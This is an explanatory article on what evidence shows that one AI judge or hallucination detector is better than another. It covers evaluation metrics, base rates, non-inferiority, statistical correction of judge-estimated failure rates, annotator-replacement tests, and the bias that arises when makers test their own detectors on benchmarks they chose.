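# Showing that one AI judge or detector is better than another: what counts as evidence

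## What judges and detectors do and how they are scored

An AI evaluator is a system that automatically assesses another AI system's output. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write summaries, answers and reports faster than people can check them, and developers now leave much of the checking to other models. The two main kinds of evaluator are judges and detectors. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score an answer or pick the better of two. A detector flags outputs that have a given fault. The best-known fault is hallucination, in which a model states something untrue or something its source does not support.

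A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot may release the one that a judge scores higher, and a company may use a detector to block flagged answers before customers see them. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, lists model comparison and output filtering among the uses of verdicts on whole answers. Developers also train models on such verdicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how a judge's choice between two responses becomes a training signal. If the judge systematically overrates long answers, the model learns to write them.

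Companies that sell evaluators, and research groups that build them, regularly announce that theirs beats the others. Vectara, an American company, has used its own detector, HHEM, to rank more than 130 language models by how often they hallucinate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Vectara, then introduced a judge called FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They wrote that it "substantially improves" on current methods. In October 2026 AI Seer, which makes the fact-checking product Facticity.AI, announced that its citation checker had classified 88 of 90 test cases correctly, "matching frontier models" (the most capable ones) at up to 115 times lower cost.

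A common claim is that one evaluator matches another's quality at a lower price, and the price differences are real. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 verdicts cost about $12 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 4 cents from JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict with probabilities and no text. A developer pays this again for every new version of a model. So the claimant, meaning whoever asserts that one evaluator beats another, often has something to sell, and the buyer has a good reason to want the claim to be true.

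### Judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the formats that developers still use. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer to a question. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against.

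In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a pairwise judge compares two assistants' answers to a user who asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's purchases of bonds affect daily life. The first assistant says three times that the money supply will increase. The second discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, picked the second answer and described it as relevant and accurate. The choice is sound, but the answer is not entirely accurate, because it says that bond purchases push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down. A test that checks only which answer the judge picked would mark GPT-4 correct despite this mistake.

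In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairings for every question. Single scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expect them to drift more when the judge model changes. A judge can also be inconsistent across formats, scoring answer A above answer B but choosing B when it sees them together. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats consistency between the two formats as part of a judge's reliability. A reference answer helps most when the judge would otherwise have to solve the problem itself. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

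### Detectors and the two meanings of hallucination

A detector usually produces a score, then compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says the agency rejected it. A detector given both texts might return 0.93, on a scale where 1 means the summary certainly contains a hallucination. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags this summary and passes another that scores 0.30. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.25, the detector flags both. It will catch more faults at the lower threshold but also raise more false alarms.

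Detectors can produce their scores in quite different ways. HHEM-2.1-Open, the public version of Vectara's detector, is a small model trained only to detect hallucinations. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Other detectors read the internal activity of the model that wrote the text, which requires access to that model. A general-purpose language model can also detect hallucinations if given a suitable prompt, so judges and detectors often appear in the same comparison. Detectors also differ in what they mark. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) contrasts Vectara's product, which returns one score for the whole answer, with LettuceDetect, which highlights suspicious fragments.

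The word "hallucination" has two meanings, and a detector built for one may be of little use for the other. Content can be unfaithful, meaning that the source supplied to the model does not support it, or non-factual, meaning that it conflicts with facts about the world. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary stating that water is odorless is unfaithful, although it is true. Conversely, a summary that repeats an error in its source is faithful but non-factual. Content can also be non-factual when there is no source document, as when a chatbot names Charles Lindbergh as the first man on the moon, another of Cossio's examples.

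An evaluator can check faithfulness with only the source and the output, but to check factuality it needs knowledge of the world, from its training or from a search. HHEM and FaithJudge check for unfaithful content. Papers use the two terms inconsistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some authors treat the source as the "fact" and so use factuality to mean faithfulness. Many papers also divide unfaithful content into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor rules out.

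### How a test of an evaluator works

To test an evaluator, researchers collect a set of outputs, obtain a label for each, and count how often the evaluator's verdicts match the labels. The labels, also called ground truth, are the verdicts treated as correct. They usually come from people, who make mistakes, so a label can be wrong. For FaithBench, 11 annotators labelled 660 summaries written by ten language models. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human votes and found agreement above 80%, about the same as the agreement between humans.

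Leaving ties aside, a pairwise judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which its choice matches the label, and random guessing would give 50%. A detector has four possible outcomes, two correct and two incorrect, and most metrics in published comparisons are different summaries of how many times each occurs.

Suppose a chatbot has written 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty according to the labels. The base rate, the share of outputs that really have the fault, is 10%. A detector flags 170 answers:

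| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The next table shows the usual metrics, calculated from these counts. Its last column shows them for a detector that never flags anything.

| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | This detector | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the labels | (80 + 810) / 1,000 | 89.0% | 90.0% |
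| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of faulty answers flagged | 80 / 100 | 80.0% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of sound answers left unflagged | 810 / 900 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that are faulty | 80 / 170 | 47.1% | undefined |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 90 + 20) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | (80.0 + 90.0) / 2 | 85.0% | 50.0% |
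| Macro F1 | Mean of F1 for faulty and F1 for sound answers | (59.3 + 93.6) / 2 | 76.5% | 47.4% |

The useless detector scores best on accuracy because nine in ten answers are sound and it gets all of those right. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving sound and unsound answers equal weight as groups. *OSReward* (2026), which tests 27 models as judges of whether software agents completed their tasks, reports balanced accuracy for this reason.

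F1 combines precision and sensitivity, the two numbers that matter to someone looking for faults. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. Here F1 is 59.3%, while the ordinary average would be 63.5%. F1 does not count the 810 sound answers that the detector correctly left alone. Macro F1 includes them by repeating the calculation with "sound" as the class to find, which gives a precision of 810 / 830, or 97.6%, a sensitivity of 810 / 900, or 90%, and an F1 of 93.6%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values, which is 76.5% for this detector. A reader who sees "F1" in an announcement therefore has to find out which version it is.

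Anyone can redo this arithmetic on a published comparison that includes the four counts, as Tamber and colleagues do for FaithJudge on a later version of FaithBench. Excluding summaries that annotators put in two intermediate categories, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained a hallucination and 27 of the 203 that were consistent with their source. Sensitivity is therefore 81.3% and specificity 86.7%. Balanced accuracy is 84.0% and macro F1 is 82.1%, matching the figures the paper reports for its best version, built on OpenAI's o3-mini. Precision is 92.3%, nearly double that of the invented detector above, even though the two have similar sensitivity and specificity. Most of that difference comes from the base rate, which is 66% in this test and 10% in the example.

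All of these metrics need a threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's scores rank the answers without one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that scores every faulty answer above every sound one gets 1. For example, if three faulty answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a faulty answer with a sound one. The faulty answer scores higher in five of those pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

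A detector can rank cases well and still flag them poorly. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested JEV as a detector on several collections, including a conversational version of RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. On that version, JEV reached a near-perfect AUROC of 0.976 but an F1 of only 0.522 at a threshold of 0.5. The collection had just 12 positive cases, and with so few, a handful of false alarms is enough to lower precision substantially.

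### Where the tools stand in 2026

The best judges are now very good at some tasks. Li and colleagues tested fifteen language-model judges on the same material. On RewardBench, which pairs better and worse answers to ordinary requests, accuracy ranged only from 87.5% to 94.3%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. Scores varied much more on JudgeBench, where the judge must identify the correct answer to a problem in mathematics, coding, reasoning or expert knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, scored 64.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1%.

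Judges that score high on one dataset can score much lower on another. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that Hossain and colleagues tested averaged 92% on RewardBench pairs but 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about safety. Judges score lowest when detecting hallucinations in free text with nothing to check it against. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general responses, half of which humans had labeled as containing hallucinations. The judges agreed with 53.5% to 56.0% of the labels, barely better than guessing, while reporting an average confidence above 90%.

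Detection against a supplied source works better but is far from solved. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on several collections of answers drawn from documents. On HaluEval, whose hallucinations a model wrote on request, a detector trained on similar examples reached an F1 of 0.996. No detector in the main comparison reached 0.7 on any of the three collections of naturally occurring hallucinations. The top score on the newest of these was 0.694, achieved by a language-model judge with a carefully written prompt and no training for the task. That judge ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, so the figures probably understate what a current judge can do. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000.

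## Saying what "better" means before comparing

The claim that "detector A outperforms judge B at hallucination detection" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify most of what determines the result. A testable version might be: "Detector A (version 2.1, threshold 0.5) is better than judge B (with the published prompt) at identifying summaries that contain at least one statement the article does not support. On five named chatbots' summaries of English news articles, its balanced accuracy against the labels of three trained annotators is at least 3 percentage points higher, and it costs no more per 1,000 summaries."

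This version specifies the outputs, the fault, the unit that receives a verdict (here a whole summary), the metric, the margin, the cost, and the versions and prompts of both evaluators. Changing any of these can change the winner. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges on three collections, MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and found that the rankings differed between collections. It also measured how often a judge changes its pick when the two answers swap positions. Three of 16 judges changed their picks at least 2.4 times as often on JudgeBench, the harder collection, as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often.

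### Benchmarks that share a name

Hallucination detectors need special care here, because benchmarks (standard test collections) for "hallucination detection" set quite different tasks. Belikova and Rykov classify them by where the faults come from, which kinds of fault the labels distinguish, and which unit of text gets a label. Three of the benchmarks in their study differ on all of these:

| Benchmark | Source of the faults | What the labels distinguish | Unit |
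|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A model wrote them on request | Hallucinated or not | Whole answer |
| RAGTruth | Models made them during ordinary tasks | Conflict with the source or lack of support, each evident or subtle | Passage within an answer |
| FAVA-Bench | Researchers inserted them | Six types, such as a wrong entity or an invented statement | Several levels |

A detector might do well on HaluEval by picking up traces of how the model wrote the hallucinations, which would not help it on RAGTruth. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat a score as describing a detector's performance on a particular benchmark.

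The unit of scoring can change a score even when the detector's output stays the same. If an answer contains one error, 80% of its claims are correct when a checker splits it into five claims, and 90% when it splits it into ten. For detectors that highlight passages, Belikova and Rykov give an example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

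They also tested how much the choice of metric matters, using 154 outputs in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against everything the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.071 when only marks with identical boundaries counted, and 0.568 when overlapping characters counted. It was 0.750 on their own metric, which accepts any mark that lies inside a reference passage. They point out that a detector would score a perfect 1 on this metric by marking a single character in every reference passage.

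### No worse, and cheaper

The claim that one evaluator is as good as another and cheaper can also be tested, using what statisticians call non-inferiority. Evaluator A is non-inferior to B if its score is no more than a stated margin below B's. AI Seer announced that its citation checker was "matching frontier models". To make that claim testable, somebody has to say how far below those models the checker could score and still count as a match.

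Suppose the non-inferiority margin is 2 points and a cheap judge scores 1 point below an expensive one. If the data are compatible with a true gap of 0.2 to 1.8 points, the cheap judge is reliably worse but still non-inferior, and a buyer may be happy with it. If the data are compatible with anything from 5 points worse to 3 points better, the claimant has not shown non-inferiority. In this second case the difference is not significant, but only because the test was too small.

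The margin should reflect what the saving is worth. A developer comparing draft prompts might accept a loss of several points to pay JEV's prices instead of GPT-6 Astra's, but a hospital filtering medical answers might not. Whoever makes the claim has to set the margin before seeing the results, because any evaluator will pass if the margin is wide enough.

Equivalence is a stricter claim than non-inferiority. It means that two scores differ by less than the margin in either direction, which is seldom what a buyer wants. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator, uses non-inferiority because an equivalence test can reject a model for being too good.

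### Filtering outputs and ranking systems

A company that blocks flagged answers needs the right verdict on each answer. It should compare judges on sensitivity and precision, measured at the threshold it will use and on answers like its own. A judge can get the overall failure rate right and still block the wrong answers, because missed faults and false alarms offset each other in the total. If 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty and a judge flags 100, of which 60 are faulty, the failure rate is correct, but the judge has let 40 faulty answers through and blocked 40 sound ones.

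When a developer uses a judge to rank chatbots, individual errors matter less, because they average out over thousands of answers unless the judge is biased towards one chatbot. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, argue that the usual tests miss this bias because they score a judge's verdicts without considering which system wrote each response. Their benchmark assesses judges by how well they rank whole systems.

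The same judge can look very different on the two kinds of test. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges each decided about 4,000 contests between nine systems, and people had already voted on the same contests. The judges agreed poorly with the individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.217 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, two of the judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes did. Two others matched the human order on 30 pairs, and the last matched it on 21, close to the 18 expected by chance.

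The low-cost models Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite were the best two judges, ahead of the larger Claude Opus and Sonnet. A majority vote of all five judges got 32 pairs right, fewer than either of the best two. These differences are only a few pairs, so they are weak evidence about which judge is best in general. But they do show that a buyer cannot infer how well a judge ranks from its price or from its agreement with individual votes.

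### Estimating a failure rate

Sometimes the developer needs the failure rate itself, for example because they will release a chatbot only if fewer than 5% of its answers contain a hallucination. The simplest estimate is the share of answers that a judge flags, but this is usually wrong by an amount that depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Let r be the true share of faulty answers. The judge flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. The other answers, a share of 1 − r, are sound, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Together:

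observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms that contain r gives a straight line:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r

The first term is the rate the judge would report for a flawless chatbot. The slope, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is how many points the observed rate changes when the true rate rises by one point. A perfect judge has a slope of 1, and a judge that flags at random has a slope of 0. The slope also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

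Two invented judges show why this matters for choosing between evaluators:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% |
| Specificity | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy when r = 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Slope | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Observed rate when r = 10% | 22% | 16% |
| Observed rate when r = 20% | 29% | 22% |

Judge B is more accurate because nine in ten answers are sound, and it judges sound answers correctly more often. But if one chatbot fails 10% of the time and another 20%, the failure rates Judge A reports for them differ by 7 points, while Judge B's differ by only 6. Judge B's rates vary slightly less by chance, which partly offsets the smaller difference, but it would still need about 10% more answers from each chatbot to establish the difference equally firmly. A developer who wants to compare chatbots would therefore be better off with Judge A, even though Judge B could truthfully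 be advertised as more accurate.

Both judges greatly overstate the 10% rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Judge A's observed rate is correct only when the true rate is 50%, and Judge B's only when it is 25%.

All of this assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every system. Suppose Judge A's specificity is 85% on chatbot X but 90% on chatbot Y, perhaps because Y's style resembles its own. If X fails 10% of the time and Y 12%, the judge's results will show failure rates of 22% for X and 19% for Y, so Y will look better even though it fails more often.

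Real judges seem to vary in this way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used judges to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, prefer Claude Opus 4 to a rival. As a judge, GPT-4o mini had a slope of 0.43 when the rival was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 when it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 votes, so some of the difference may be chance.

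### Correcting a judge with human labels

Anyone who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Judge A's 22% this gives (0.22 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70, which is the correct 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for screening tests. In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a small sample that people have also labelled. The formula divides any error in these estimates by the slope, so with a slope of 0.2 an error becomes five times as large.

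Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, measures the judge's average error directly instead of using the two error rates. Suppose the judge flags 22% of 10,000 answers. People label 200 answers and find 21 faulty (10.5%), while the judge flags 45 of the same 200 (22.5%). The judge's rate is 12 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 22 − 12, or 10%. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. If they are uninformative, the weight falls to zero and the estimate depends only on the human labels.

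Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods on three pairs of models with 414 to 494 contests each, giving each method only 10% of the human votes. They computed 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. The intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. An interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate. For some pairs, the intervals from the uncorrected judges never contained the true win rate in 1,000 repetitions.

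Even in the best of these results, adding hundreds of verdicts from a judge gained nothing, because by the standard formula the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. Lee and colleagues got narrower Rogan–Gladen intervals, 0.178 to 0.267 wide at the 95% level, with GPT-4.1 mini judging six older chatbots. Those ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so the better answer was probably easier to spot. But on Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tried, even after correction, beat the same number of human labels used alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini did beat human labels alone.

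Their condition for beating human labels is that a judge with a Rogan–Gladen correction, if its sensitivity and specificity are equal, needs at least 85.4% on both when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 10%. Judge A falls short. At a true rate of 10%, its corrected estimate is 1.7 times as uncertain as one from the human labels alone, no matter how many answers it judges.

PPI++ makes better use of the same verdicts. The variance formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues shows how much each judge helps a developer with 200 human labels and a very large number of judged answers. At a true rate of 10%, Judge A makes the 200 labels as informative as about 269, and Judge B as about 264. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would make them as informative as about 507. For this purpose, the difference between A and B is equivalent to five human labels, so anyone who charges extra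 for a small improvement should expect buyers to ask why they shouldn't label a few more answers instead.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference, unlike Rogan–Gladen, goes wrong when the base rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the answers under study. If half of the labelled answers are faulty, Judge A's two kinds of error cancel, so the method makes no correction and leaves the estimate at 22% when the truth is 10%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. The labelled sample should therefore be a random draw from the answers that the developer cares about.

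The same straight line can turn a release rule's limit on failures into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a given limit. With Judge A, a 5% limit on failures becomes an 18.5% limit on flagged answers, which the method lowers to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, the method beat a test on the human labels alone only when the judge had high sensitivity and few false alarms. No practical method did as well as an ideal one that knew the judge's error rates exactly. A judge whose error rates are well established can therefore be more useful than a slightly better one whose error rates have not been measured carefully.

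### When people disagree about quality

Sensitivity and specificity can be computed only if every answer has a correct label. People often disagree about qualities such as helpfulness or persuasiveness, so a judge that matches the majority 70% of the time may be doing as well as any individual could. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with the annotators one at a time.

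The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator agrees more closely with the others. Suppose three people rate an answer 4, 4 and 2, and the judge gives it 4. With the third person set aside, the judge matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. With the first person set aside, the judge and that person each match one of the remaining two, so they tie, and a tie counts as a win for both.

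This gives the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. The procedure repeats this test for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

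The margin represents the cost of hiring people, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. A judge can thus pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and it can fall further short of experts than of crowd workers. The result also depends on the prompt. On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, GPT-4o mini beat none of the annotators with a plain prompt, but it beat an average of 77% of them when the prompt included four examples.

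Passing the test shows that a judge is an acceptable substitute for a person, but not that it is better than another judge that also passes. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend using the average share of items on which the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. The number of annotators beaten is too coarse, since with three annotators it can take only four values.

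The original test requires the same people to label every item, but 11 of the 20 datasets in Omar and colleagues' follow-up didn't meet that requirement. Their version draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a set margin. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04 when the judge's rating is swapped in.

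Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. About 100 items were often enough. One dataset, of labelled images, also had correct answers to check against. On that dataset, eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is not very informative when people hardly agree with each other, because almost any rating then agrees with theirs about as well as theirs agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

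Disagreement can also arise because an item has several defensible ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Suppose a comment could be a joke or an insult, so both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable, but the form allows only one choice. If people who find both ratings reasonable tend to tick "not toxic", and a judge that also treats both as reasonable ticks "toxic", the test records a disagreement even though they interpret the comment the same way. A second judge that misses the possible insult will tick "not toxic", match the people and get a higher score.

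Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable, then assessing the judge on the task it will perform. If the judge will filter outputs, they measure how often it and the human panel would make the same decision to allow or suppress an output. If the judge will estimate a rate, they measure the difference between its rate and the panel's. In experiments with nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks, judges chosen this way performed up to 31% better than judges chosen by agreement with labels from raters who had to pick a single option.

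## Choosing test data that does not favour the claimant

In hallucination detection, the company that makes one of the detectors often chooses the test data. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 6,500 examples and compared seven detectors on it. All four authors worked at Quotient AI, whose own detector came first, with an accuracy of 82.1% and an F1 of 0.840.

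### How the HalluMix result depends on the mix

Emery and colleagues assembled HalluMix from three kinds of existing collections. In the first kind, people had marked whether a short statement follows from a text, and the team labelled every statement that did not follow as a hallucination. The second kind consists of questions and answers, and the team created wrong answers by, for example, swapping a correct number for another from the same passage. The third kind consists of documents with human-written summaries. The team treated these summaries as faithful and created hallucinated ones by pairing summaries with the wrong documents.

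Two competitors finished only 1.3 points behind Quotient's detector. The next table averages the accuracies that Emery and colleagues published for each source collection, for four of the seven detectors:

| Detector (maker) | Short statements | Questions and answers | Summaries | All three, equal weight | Published overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections (Quotient AI) | 87.3% | 82.3% | 72.4% | 80.7% | 82.1% |
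| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (Bespoke Labs) | 90.4% | 77.5% | 69.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| Lynx 8B (Patronus AI) | 70.4% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | 73.5% | 73.2% | 82.5% | 76.4% | 74.9% |

Quotient's detector leads overall because it comes second on both of the tasks with short texts. It is not first on any of the three tasks, and on summaries it is sixth of seven. Emery and colleagues describe the three tasks as having roughly equal shares of the benchmark, but the published totals of all seven detectors fit a mix of about 38% short statements, 41% questions and 21% summaries. With equal shares, Lynx would lead by 0.3 points. That gap is far too small to show that Lynx is the better detector, but even this modest change in the mix changes which detector comes first.

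Emery and colleagues disclose much of this. They show that Lynx drops from third to fifth place when they leave out the summaries, and they explain why their own detector does badly on long texts. It checks one sentence at a time, so it can fail to identify what "he" or "the company" refers to, and it flags almost every long summary. On this evidence, a buyer who needs to check long summaries should prefer Lynx or HHEM, despite the headline result.

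### How makers fare on data they chose

Patronus AI also released a detector and a benchmark together. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Lynx models and HaluBench, a collection of 15,000 answers on which the larger Lynx model came first. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction for detectors that read a model's internal activity and tested it on questions they had generated themselves.

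However, a team's own detector does not always come first in the team's tests. Vectara built FaithBench, but its detectors did not come first on it. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined five existing metrics into a new one, which finished behind GPT-4.

| Who chose the data | Data | Their own evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
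| Emery and colleagues | HalluMix, which they built | Quotient Detections | First of 7 on accuracy (82.1%, next best 80.8%) |
| Ravi and colleagues | HaluBench, which they built | Lynx 70B | First of 11 on accuracy (87.4%, GPT-4o 86.5%) |
| Yeats and colleagues | Questions they generated | Three detectors with their correction | AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, against 0.55 to 0.56 without it |
| Bao and colleagues | FaithBench, which they built | HHEM-2.1 | Third of 12 on balanced accuracy, sixth on macro F1 |
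| Kulkarni and colleagues | Five sets from two existing benchmarks | A combination of five metrics | Second of 6 on average (0.72, GPT-4 0.74) |

These five cases were picked for illustration, so they cannot show how often makers win. The last row is also less clear than it looks, because Kulkarni and colleagues scored GPT-4 by weighted F1 but scored their own combination by the area under a precision-recall curve, and the two scales are not comparable. Still, a result that goes against its publisher's interest deserves more trust than one that serves it. When Vectara reports that GPT-4-Turbo beat HHEM on Vectara's own benchmark, there is little reason to suspect that the company designed the test to favour itself.

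### What other sciences learned about self-assessment

Bioinformatics researchers had noticed the same pattern by 2011. *The self-assessment trap*, a post from that year on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a meeting about programs that match short stretches of DNA to a genome. Every speaker showed a results table with their own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best and that each speaker had adjusted the assessment to suit their own method. The post also mentions a 2011 paper in which Norel and colleagues at IBM described the problem as pervasive in systems biology.

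The Bowtie story suggests ignoring the maker's own row when reading any maker's comparison. A company cares where its own product ranks but usually cares little how its competitors rank against each other. Without the maker's row, GPT-4o is the best model in the HaluBench comparison, and MiniCheck and Lynx tie on accuracy on HalluMix. If the same product keeps coming second in tables published by different rivals, it is probably very good.

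Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, compares the problem to one in medicine, where published results tend to make a new therapy look better than it is. She attributes this to several causes that reinforce each other, including selective reporting and the search for a significant result. The developer of a new method can exaggerate its performance without intending to deceive, by trying several datasets and reporting only those on which it works. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* notes that medical researchers have detailed guidelines for designing and reporting studies, while people who compare computational methods have surprisingly little guidance.

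The usual remedy is a neutral comparison study, in which the people running it have no stake in any of the methods. Neutrality is a matter of degree, since a university group may favour the kind of method it knows best. Some fields go further and hold competitions in which the organisers keep the correct answers secret. One example is CASP, for protein structures, which *Critical assessment in the age of AI* credits with much of that field's progress.

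Makers can reasonably reply that they built a benchmark because no suitable one existed. Emery and colleagues wanted long answers checked against several documents, but most earlier collections had short answers and a single passage. Ravi and colleagues wanted questions from finance and medicine. Bao and colleagues wanted summaries by recent models, because the existing collections used outdated ones. All three gaps were real. Companies that sell detectors are often the first to notice what customers need, and they can afford the work.

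This reply justifies building the benchmark, but the benchmark is still not sufficient evidence for the maker's own product. The same people decided what counts as a hallucination, which tasks matter and how the detector should work, so one set of assumptions probably shaped all three. A maker can release the benchmark for others to use and support its own claim with data from another source.

### How data can favour one side without bad faith

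Test data can favour a detector if it comes from the same source as the detector's training data. Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx on four collections, including PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts) and DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage), which are both also in HalluMix. On the PubMedQA part of HalluMix, Lynx 8B scored 92.8% and the next best detector 67.0%. On DROP, Lynx scored 87.8% and the next best 80.6%. Some of the difference may be due to skill, because Lynx also did well on long scientific summaries that were not in its listed training data. But a company that doesn't check medical abstracts should not expect the 26-point lead Lynx had on PubMedQA.

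Here the advantage went to a competitor of the benchmark's maker, so even a neutral organiser has to check for such an advantage. Keeping the training and test examples separate does not remove the advantage, because examples from one collection share topics, format and the method used to produce the errors. Anyone can download most of these benchmarks, so a general-purpose judge released in 2026 may also have been trained on their questions and labels.

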